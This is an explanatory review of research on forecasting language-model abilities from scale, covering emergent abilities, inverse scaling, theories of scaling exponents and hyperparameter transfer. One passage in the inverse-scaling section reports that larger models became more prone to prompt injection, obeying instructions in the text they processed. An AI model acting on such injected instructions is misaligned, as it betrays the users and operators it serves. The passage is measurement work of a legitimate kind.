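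*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines a further complication with multiple-choice tests, where a model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A larger model might raise the probability of the right option from 30 to 35 per cent and that of a wrong option from 25 to 40 per cent. Its loss on the right answer would improve, but its answer would change from right to wrong.

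Bhagia and colleagues fitted their curves without data from the two large models, so their predictions for those models were forecasts. But they also compared their main version of the method with others. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the main version missed by 17 per cent for the smaller of the two models, while a version based on the loss on ordinary web text missed by 1.4 per cent. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the main version did better. Someone forecasting a new model has to choose a version before knowing which will work.

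### GPT-4 and the HumanEval problems

OpenAI left out the intermediate loss when it forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in the language Python. It extrapolated directly from compute, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's. A model's *pass rate* on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program, and the formula was

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

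where E is the average over the chosen problems, C is compute, and α and k are fitted constants.

Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives a different result from averaging the pass rates themselves. If a model passes one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the ordinary average is 50 per cent, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30 per cent. Raising the second pass rate to 20 per cent raises the ordinary average to 55 per cent and the logarithmic one to 42 per cent, so progress on hard problems counts for much more in the logarithmic average. OpenAI did not report having forecast GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67 per cent.

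The logarithm of zero is undefined, and very low pass rates are hard to measure. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts, and it left out the 15 hardest. It divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its graph shows only the third-easiest group, where GPT-4 lies very close to the curve. OpenAI described the forecasts for the other groups as almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

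OpenAI did not explain why the prediction was wrong. One possible reason is that the formula has no minimum failure rate, so it implies that failures on easy problems fall towards zero as compute grows. A few failures that persist despite more compute would be enough to make the prediction wrong.

OpenAI said that these registered predictions used only information available before training began, but it did not publish the record or give figures for the errors. The forecast also covered only abilities that the small models already had to some degree. Predicting performance on problems that no small model could solve would have been a harder test, and a more useful one for anyone worried about abilities that might appear suddenly in a new model.

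A thousandfold extrapolation may also be longer than the method can usually support. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested a similar formula, with a floor, by *backtesting*, which means forecasting the results of the model that used the most compute from those that used less, after all of them have been trained. On its benchmark, the forecasts were useful if some of the smaller models used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When all of them used less than that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

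### Downward trends that turned round

On some tests, larger models do worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find such tests, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners out of 99 entries. One winner, Memo Trap, asks the model to end a famous quotation with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. Another, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In the worked examples in the prompt, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. In the question that follows, a bad bet happens to win, and larger models were more likely to call it a good decision.

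Entrants had to show the decline on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tests on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to check that entrants had not picked questions that exploited quirks of GPT-3. Most winning tests showed a decline in most model families, so the trend carried over to models the entrants had not seen, as long as those models were roughly similar in scale.

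The downward trend carried over much less well to larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tests on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest PaLM model had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance kept falling on only four tests. It fell and then rose on six, and improved throughout on one. McKenzie and colleagues also obtained some results for GPT-4.

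| Test | PaLM, as size increased | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Fell, then rose strongly | 100 per cent |
| Modus Tollens (a logical inference) | Fell, then partly recovered | Nearly perfect |
| Repetitive Algebra | Rose | Nearly perfect |
| Into the Unknown (choosing useful new information) | Fell | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression (breaking a pattern on request) | Fell | Mixed |
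| Memo Trap | Fell, with a slight rise at the end | Worse than every GPT-3 model |

Extending the downward lines would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-4 on at least four of these six tests. But a "U-shaped" result did not always mean a full recovery. On Memo Trap and two other tests that Wei and colleagues counted as U-shaped, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the small ones.

Wei and colleagues suggest that these tests contain a *distractor task*, an easier task that resembles the real one. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task instead of the real one and get the answer wrong, while the largest models do the real task. For example, one test inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. A medium-sized model may know the answer to the original question and overlook the "not". The explanation is plausible, but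 they proposed it after seeing the curves and did not test it. It also gives no way to calculate how large a model must be before its performance recovers, so a forecaster could not have used it to predict that Hindsight Neglect would recover by GPT-4 and Memo Trap would not.

Trends can also reverse from improvement to decline. One winning test measures vulnerability to *prompt injection*, in which the text a model is processing contains instructions it should ignore. Models improved as they learned to do the basic task, until their training compute reached about 10²¹ operations. Beyond that, they got worse as they became better at following instructions, including the ones they should have ignored. A forecaster who had results only from the smaller models would have predicted steady improvement.

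### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In the inverse-scaling tests, small models' results at least showed a trend that could be extrapolated. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models' results showed no such trend. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³.

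Results on a test called Word in Context show how a run of failures can mislead. In this test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers thought the architecture or training objective might be to blame and suggested trying a different design. The largest PaLM model did better than chance with about eight times the compute and no such redesign.

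Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Many of the tests use *exact match*, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model has the same chance p of getting each token right, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then p¹⁰. The table uses invented numbers in which every tenfold increase in compute raises p by 10 percentage points.

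| Compute | Loss per token | Each token right | 5-token answer right | 10-token answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 60% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 70% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% |

On a test with 100 ten-token answers, the five models would score around 0, 1, 3, 11 and 35. The chance of getting a token right rose steadily, but these scores make the ability seem to appear suddenly in the fourth model. A forecaster could have predicted the last two scores by extending the per-token figures for the first three models, but those models' exact-match scores would have been almost useless for this.

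Schaeffer and colleagues derived three predictions from their explanation and tested them on GPT-3's arithmetic. If they scored the same answers with a metric that gives partial credit, the jump should become a smooth curve. If they kept exact match but used many more questions, small models should score slightly above zero. Longer answers should lower the exact-match score in roughly the way the last two columns of the table differ. All three predictions were correct. The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that most of its metrics never produced a jump. In image-processing networks, which nobody had described as having emergent abilities, they created apparent jumps by choosing a suitable metric.

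The first of these predictions was less risky than it looks, because Wei and colleagues had already suggested that scoring by exact match could make gradual progress look like a jump. They had also reported that, for six of the emergent BIG-Bench tests, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they doubted that the scoring method fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

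Du, Zeng and colleagues made this objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size, and found that models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. The thresholds remained when they used continuous metrics, which change gradually with a model's probabilities.

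They also argued that some of the other side's smooth curves measure the wrong thing. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth (lower is better). Consider a test with four options, each correct equally often. A model that is always certain of the first option scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model has learned anything about which answer goes with which question. A smooth fall in the Brier score could therefore come from a model becoming less overconfident, while its ability to choose the right answer appears later and more abruptly.

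Du and colleagues make the stronger case on multiple-choice tests, and Schaeffer and colleagues on arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tests where a jump persists, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a more recent review, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples.

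Du and colleagues found their loss thresholds by training models that crossed them, so a developer whose models all still score at chance on a task can't use the method to forecast how much further the loss must fall before scores improve.

### Forecasts of unseen models and fits to known results

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second step of the forecast, from loss to score, has a simple form. They reanalysed 46 tests from an earlier study and found a close straight-line relation between score and loss, after a standard transformation of the loss, in 18 of them (39 per cent). In the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy for a close fit.

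The relation between loss and test scores could also change with details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two research groups had both used, and on three of them the groups found different trends. On CommonsenseQA, where the groups used different numbers of answer choices, one group's scores changed direction as the loss fell, while the other's followed a clean curve. On BoolQ, one group's results showed no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses for one to be visible. For a test of conversational question answering, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training collections seemed better.

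This analysis measured fit and made no forecasts. Scores on a test without a straight-line relation might still be predictable with another formula, and a relation that fits well might fail at a larger scale, as Kaplan's law did for model size.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) also fitted curves to known results, but its findings are more encouraging. It compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to test questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different points in training). Models with the same training data and the same loss on general text also had closely matched losses on the tests, even across Llama and Mamba, two very different architectures. Changing the training data moved the whole curve, and even removing duplicate documents shifted it slightly. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues named this pattern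 *perplexity-capability correspondence*.

The name slightly overstates what Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured, which was loss on correct answers rather than scores. On ARC-Challenge, their Mamba models never did better than chance, although their loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve well. Du and colleagues found equal scores at equal loss, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in their abilities. The restriction to fixed training data is also severe in practice, since developers keep changing their data. If the training data changed from model to model, nobody can safely infer abilities from a record like OpenAI's 2026 loss figures.

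In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a formula like OpenAI's, with two constants and no intermediate loss, to the smaller models, and used it to predict the scores on 12 tests of held-out models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 points, and errors on individual tests ranged from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

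Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula with six constants. It fitted the smaller models more closely but predicted the larger ones slightly worse, which is the overfitting that Hitchcock and Sober warned about. Two-step forecasts did worse still, with average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the two-constant formula in the same comparison. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the loss forecast, which the second step magnifies.

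Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they tried to predict accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, the average error was more than 30 points. But they were extrapolating much further. By the usual estimate of 6ND, training the largest ladder model took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, and training the two target models took roughly 80 and 200 times as many. Their target models also had several hundred training tokens per parameter, while Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio at 20 for this test. Neither result shows which method is better in general.

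The gap between Lourie's 39 per cent and Krajewski's small errors is probably also due to experimental conditions. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and one mixture of data, and they excluded from the fit any model that scored less than 5 points above chance. When they trained on web text alone, scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance, so there was no trend to extend. A developer who keeps the recipe fixed and picks a test on which small models already make some progress has a good chance of forecasting the score of a model several times larger. For a test picked without this check, Lourie and colleagues' figure is the better guide.

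*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), from Stanford University, tries to extend forecasts to problems that small models can't solve. It adds hints of varying strength to the questions, so that even weak models get some of them right, and estimates how accuracy changes with the hints and the scale of the model. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, it forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 per cent. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12. The hinted forecast covers the same thousandfold gap in compute as OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, without leaving out the problems that small models fail.

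## Deriving the scaling exponent from text statistics

The forecasts of losses and test scores all use constants that researchers measured by training smaller models. If a theory gave the most informative of these constants, the exponent, in advance, developers could estimate how much adding text would help before training any model, and researchers could test the theory by measuring the exponent. Researchers have proposed several such theories since 2020. Most of them easily produce a power law, but getting the right exponent for a real language model has been much harder.

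### Dimensions, skills and overlapping features

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, supposed that a network arranges its data on a surface with d dimensions and uses its parameters to divide the surface into small regions, with a straight-line approximation in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many parameters. It divides the error by 4 and the squared error by 16, so the loss should be proportional to N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters.

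The formula worked well for small networks trained to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 inputs and roughly for image classifiers, but much worse for language models. The exponent Kaplan's team had measured for language models, 0.076, implies about 53 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2, and 90 dimensions would give an exponent of 0.044. This did not refute the theory, because they had derived 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, which some data would exceed. The first layer had 50 to 80 dimensions, which would have matched, but they did not use that estimate because they did not trust it.

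*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats learning as acquiring separate skills, starting with the most frequently needed. If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), the skills a model still lacks after learning the first n add a loss proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, α is also the exponent for model size.

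They first tried this on 500 artificial puzzles whose frequencies they had set using α = 0.4. The loss should have fallen as a power of training steps with an exponent of 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. Networks learned the rarer puzzles faster than the theory assumed, though correcting for this raises the prediction only to about 0.35.

For language, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" used Pythia, a family of openly available models. Loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, so a graph of skill frequency against rank, on logarithmic axes, should have a slope of −1.08. The paper sorted 10,000 predicted tokens into groups that seemed to use the same skill, and the group sizes gave a slope of −1.24. It put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two slopes are compatible, but a margin of 0.2 allows a model-size exponent anywhere from 0.04 to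 0.44. On the puzzles, the same sorting method gave a slope of −1.1 when the true one was −1.4.

A third theory concerns a network's width m, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Language models represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argued that the average squared overlap is about 1/m, and that the loss it causes should be proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. Four existing model families gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 instead of the predicted 1, and the published Chinchilla results imply 0.88 ± 0.06. The theory came closer than the other two did for language, although both figures are about two margins of error too low. It does not cover the number of layers, so it can't give an exponent for the total number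 of parameters.

Results for simpler models are more exact. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how the loss depends on width when a model predicts each token from only the one before it. The derived curves closely match results on two collections of real text. But according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the mathematics, rigorous theories of scaling do not yet cover the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

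### From correlations to an exponent

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate the exponent for real language models from two properties of their training text. The theory applies when the network is large enough, and has trained for long enough, that the amount of text is what limits it. Its main idea is that a model trained on more text can use words further back in the context.

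The first property is how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with the distance between them. For every pair of tokens μ and ν, and every distance n, Cagnetta and colleagues calculated

C(n) = P(μ, with ν following n places later) − P(μ) P(ν)

This is zero if the two tokens occur at that distance as often as expected by chance. The values for all pairs form a large table, and its largest singular value, which measures the strength of its strongest pattern, falls roughly as n^−β.

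A model has to detect these patterns in a limited sample. With P training tokens, the random error in such frequencies is proportional to P^(−1/2), just as quadrupling the size of an opinion poll halves its error. The model can detect a pattern at distance n only if n^−β is larger than some multiple of P^(−1/2). The greatest usable distance is therefore

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much the extra context helps. Let H_n be the lowest average loss that any predictor could achieve from the previous n tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its floor, H_∞, as a power law, so that H_n − H_∞ is proportional to n^−γ. This is a version of a conjecture that Hilberg published in 1990. A model that makes good use of the last n* tokens, and no use of earlier ones, has a loss of about H_n*. Substituting the formula for n* gives

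L(P) − H_∞ ∝ (n*)^−γ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent is therefore γ/(2β). It is large if additional context removes a lot of uncertainty, and small if correlations between distant tokens are so weak that detecting them takes a lot of text.

The theory derives one power law from two others, but it doesn't explain why text has those two. It therefore only partly answers why the loss follows power laws at all, which Simon and colleagues called an open question.

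### The predicted and measured exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories (short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). For TinyStories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the exponent is 0.325/1.76 ≈ 0.185. Ten times as much text should make the usable context 3.7 times longer and reduce the loss above the floor by 35 per cent. For WikiText, β is 0.94 and γ is 0.265, so the exponent is 0.265/1.88 ≈ 0.141, and ten times as much text should reduce the loss above the floor by 28 per cent. Halving the loss above the floor would take just over 40 times as much text for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for WikiText.

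They then trained separate models on several amounts of text, with various maximum context lengths, and took the lowest loss for each amount. In the table, the predicted ranges extend one standard error either way, and the measured ranges are 95 per cent intervals.

| Text | Predicted exponent | Measured, five smallest amounts of text | Measured, all amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.149 to 0.175 |
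| WikiText | 0.116 to 0.166 | 0.132 to 0.155 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The predictions are good for the smaller amounts of text and less good overall. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger amounts, and from the ninth amount on, the central prediction of 0.185 is above the measured range. This may be because the usable context is approaching the model's maximum, where Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail. On WikiText, the central prediction is slightly below the final measured range, but its margin of error covers the gap. The theory also implies the loss should fall faster on TinyStories than on WikiText. The fits to the smaller amounts support this, though the ranges for all amounts overlap.

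The theory makes a more detailed prediction about the loss at each position in the text. As the amount of training text grows, a model's loss after 4 previous tokens falls along a different curve from its loss after 64. The theory predicts that dividing the amount of text by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ will move all these curves onto a single one. The curves for the models based on GPT-2's design did nearly coincide on both collections, and the match was visibly worse with values of β outside its margin of error.

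A reduced version of Meta's LLaMA was an exception. On TinyStories, its curves came together best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the 0.88 measured from the text. A β of 0.65 would give an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues leave this conflict between the two tests for future work.

### How independent the prediction is

Cagnetta and colleagues say that their theory has no free parameters. This is true of the formula once β and γ are known. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens, without a network. But γ can't be found by counting at these scales because there are too many possible contexts. Their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 550 billion sequences of just three tokens. To estimate γ, they therefore trained language models and used the losses as estimates of H_n.

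The researchers estimated γ and measured the exponent using the same set of training runs. They estimated γ from how the loss of the model trained on the most text fell with the number of previous tokens, and measured the exponent from how the average loss fell with the amount of training text. They did not adjust γ to fit the measured exponent, so the agreement is evidence for the theory. Several network designs gave consistent values of γ, which suggests that it is mostly a property of the text.

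Even so, by the time the researchers could estimate γ, they had already trained the model at the far end of the curve they wanted to predict, so this was not a forecast made before training. They also had to choose which measurements to include. On WikiText, the correlations fade in two stages, and the researchers fitted β only to distances of up to 32 tokens, the range they considered relevant to the amounts of text they used. Their central estimate of γ for WikiText comes from only three points. In the grades of evidence described earlier, the result belongs at best with theories that the same researchers derived and tested in one paper.

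The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. If it learns slowly, the loss from using nearby words badly falls with a smaller exponent, δ, and eventually dominates. The predicted exponent is therefore the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). One GPT-2-style model trained on TinyStories did learn fast enough for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks, kernel methods (which use fixed features) and models based on counting phrases to fail this condition. They also cite an artificial language on which convolutional networks, a design common in image processing, learn faster than the theory allows. Predicting the exponent therefore requires knowing that the network is of the right kind, as well as measuring the text statistics.

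The tests were small by current standards. The GPT-2-style models had 98 to 600 million parameters, and their usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial developers train models on trillions of tokens, with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more, and Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same mechanism limits those models.

### The proposal that exponents are universal

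Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the text at all. They propose

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), m is width, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the floor. Changes in data or design would alter the coefficients c but leave the exponents at 1/3, 1 and 1. The width term comes from the theory of overlapping features, and the depth term from the idea that similar layers average out one another's errors.

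*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent of 1/3. A language model scores each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. To give one token nearly all the probability, it needs large differences between scores. If s is the typical size of the scores, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/s and its gradient to 1/s². Training therefore increases s at a rate proportional to 1/s², so s grows as the cube root of training time τ and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). The derivation does not explain why, in the Pythia models, the scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at about the same rate.

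Liu and Gore compared Cagnetta's exponents with other results and concluded that an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 fits early training, while one closer to 1/3 fits later training. They suggest that each theory may be right for a different stage. In Cagnetta's own TinyStories results, the exponent fell as the amount of text grew, but the limited context length could have hidden a rise.

Some of the disagreement may come from how each group measured the exponent. If the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.0 when the training text grows tenfold, the exponent is 0.12 with a floor of zero. With a floor of 1.7, the excess loss falls from 2.3 to 1.3 and the exponent is 0.25. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their learning curves without subtracting a floor, although their formula contains one. They treated γ the same way, which lowers both the predicted and the measured exponent, so the two may still match. But their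 exponents are not directly comparable with ones measured above a floor. Exponents measured on the Pythia models also differ widely by method. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.037 to 0.06 for loss against training steps, while Liu and Gore, who fitted a floor for each model and used τ instead of steps, got 0.31 to 0.37.

The evidence for universality comes mostly from models that already existed, including Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, so it is largely accommodation. Two reviews also give reasons for doubt. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that exponents can change with how researchers prepare the data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* notes that they seem to depend more on the data than on the details of the network.

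Training models on a new collection of text could help distinguish the two proposals. Cagnetta's theory implies that the exponent will depend on the collection's β and γ, whereas Liu and Gore expect well-trained models to have the same exponents as before, with different coefficients. Developers need the coefficients to find the best ratio of text to parameters, which in Liu and Gore's formula is the cube of the ratio of the text coefficient to the model-size coefficient. Neither theory gives the coefficients' values, so predicting a loss would still require training smaller models first.

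## Infinite-width theory and the transfer of hyperparameters

Developers also use small models to choose the hyperparameters of large ones, especially the learning rate, which requires knowing how the best setting changes with size. The most widely used theoretical answer comes from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. An earlier theory of such networks had described real ones badly. The two theories differ mainly in how they scale the weights as the width grows.

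### The neural tangent kernel

If the weights θ stay close enough to their starting values θ₀ during training, a straight-line approximation gives the network's output f for an input x:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x, θ₀) is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the effect on the output of a small change in that weight. If the list stays fixed, training the network is the same as linear regression with the numbers in the list as features. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how similar two inputs are in these features:

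K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x′, θ₀)

When gradient descent corrects an error on x′, the output for x also moves, by an amount proportional to K(x, x′).

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They proved that as the layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel stays fixed during training, for any training time up to a set limit (restated in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2019). This made the mathematics much easier because it replaced a highly non-convex problem, which can have many separate valleys, with a convex one, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest loss (*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, 2024).

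The result depends on how the network scales its weights. Take a network with one hidden layer of n units:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the weights uᵢ and vᵢ start as random numbers of size about 1. Because of the factor 1/√n, a training step with a fixed learning rate moves each uᵢ by only about 1/√n. Each unit's change then shifts the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, so the n units together shift it by about 1. With a million units, the output can change by 1 while each uᵢ changes by 0.001. The network learns, but its units respond to almost the same inputs as they did before training.

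Applied to real networks, the theory predicts that a network's internal features will hardly change during training and that its kernel will perform as well as the network itself.

In experiments, ordinary networks did better than the kernels that describe them at infinite width. In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues calculated the exact kernel for infinitely wide convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it classified about 77 per cent correctly. This was a large improvement on earlier kernels of this kind, but roughly 6 percentage points below an ordinary network of the same design. Learned features matter even more for language. In the kernel limit, the vectors that represent words keep their random starting values, so the vectors for words with similar meanings never move closer together. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu found that real networks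 did better than the kernel on a word-vector task. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) froze a transformer's word vectors at their random values, and the loss got worse even though every later layer could still learn.

None of this refutes the theorem, which concerns a limit that real networks need not be near.

### A limit in which features change

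Changing the factor in front of the sum from 1/√n to 1/n gives a different limit. If the learning rate also grows in proportion to n, each uᵢ now changes substantially in a training step, by about 1. Each unit still changes the output by about 1/n, so the total change is about 1. Several groups worked out this *mean-field* limit around 2018, at first only for networks with one hidden layer.

Yang extended the approach to deep networks in a series of papers called *Tensor Programs*. In 2021, Yang and Hu classified the possible ways of scaling a network with its width. The resulting limits either behave like a kernel or learn features, as Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recount in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*. Yang and Hu then looked for the scaling that changes every layer as much as possible without anything growing out of control. They called it the *maximal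 update parametrisation*, or μP.

Two requirements lead to the rules of μP. The outputs of each layer should start at the same size whatever the width, and a training step should change them by the same amount whatever the width. Consider a hidden layer with n inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. Its output number i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ

At the start of training, the weights are random and unrelated to the inputs, so many of the n terms cancel. If a typical weight has size σ, the sum typically has size σ√n. To keep this at 1, σ must be 1/√n, which is 1/16 for a width of 256 and 1/64 for a width of 4,096.

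The n terms of an update add up instead of cancelling. The gradient for Wᵢⱼ is the error signal at output i multiplied by xⱼ, so the sign of each weight's change matches its input. Developers usually train language models with Adam, a version of gradient descent that moves every weight by about η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. The output therefore changes by about ηn. With η = 0.001, this is 0.26 at width 256 but 4.1 at width 4,096, about four times the size of the original output. Dividing η by 16 for the wider layer brings the change back to 0.26, so the learning rate of a hidden layer should be proportional to 1/n.

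The same reasoning gives rules for the other layers.

| Layer | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate with Adam | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (turns each token into a vector) | Constant | Constant | It looks up one vector, so nothing adds up across the width |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | Updates add up over n inputs |
| Output | 1/n² | 1/n | Changes in the layer below may also line up with the initial weights |

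The usual setup, the *standard parametrisation*, gives the output weights a variance of 1/n and normally uses one learning rate for every layer. In a very wide network, no single rate suits every layer, because a rate low enough to keep the hidden layers stable leaves the word vectors in the embedding layer almost untrained.

Under μP, an engineer sets one base learning rate and the rules convert it into a rate for each layer. The theory predicts that the best base rate for a narrow network will also be best for a wide one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, named the procedure based on this prediction *μTransfer*. An engineer tunes a small network, copies its settings to a large one and trains the large network once.

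The theory doesn't quite guarantee that transferring hyperparameters from a small network to a large one will be useful. If the small network were already so wide that widening it changed nothing, the large network would have the same loss and there would be no reason to train it. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at a width where the loss is still improving. Yang and colleagues found that it does, but said they could not explain why and left the question to future work.

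### The first tests

Yang and colleagues first trained simple networks on CIFAR-10. As the width grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten in the standard parametrisation but stayed about the same under μP. They then tested the procedure on larger models.

| Task | Parameters of tuned model | Parameters of target model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English translation | 4 million | 40 million | Median translation score of 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the target directly with equal compute |
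| English to German translation | 15 million | 211 million | Median translation score of 26.34, against 26.40 with the software's default settings |
| BERT-large, a model that fills in missing words | 13 million | 350 million | Test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 with published settings |
| A version of GPT-3 | 40 million | 6.7 billion | Validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 with the original settings |

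In the first three cases, they also copied settings from the small model without μP, and training diverged every time. Tuning for BERT-large used about as much compute as training it once, and the same search provided the settings for a smaller BERT model. For GPT-3, tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run, and the resulting model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

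The GPT-3 comparison had two flaws, which Yang and colleagues disclosed. They retrained the original model but mistakenly gave it a different way of encoding the positions of words. The μP model also kept diverging, so they had to train it with more precise arithmetic than the original. The prediction was that the transferred settings would be the best ones for the large model, and a good loss doesn't show that. Lingle (2024) made this point in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* and set out to test the prediction.

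### Independent tests

Lingle's largest test used four networks, from 2 million to 10 billion parameters excluding embeddings, and tried three base learning rates on each. The same rate was best at all four sizes, so tuning on the smallest network would have identified the best of the three rates for one several thousand times larger. However, each rate was four times the one before, and at 10 billion parameters the best two gave losses of 2.167 and 2.169. In a search with finer steps, the best rate drifted slightly with width.

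The prediction looks more impressive when compared with results without μP. In Lingle's tests of the standard parametrisation, the best learning rate fell by a factor of 16 as the width grew by the same factor, from 128 to 2,048. This matches the theory's rule for hidden layers, although the best rate for the widest model was the lowest one tried, so the true drop may be larger. Using the narrowest model's best rate for the widest model would have given a loss of 7.2 instead of 2.7.

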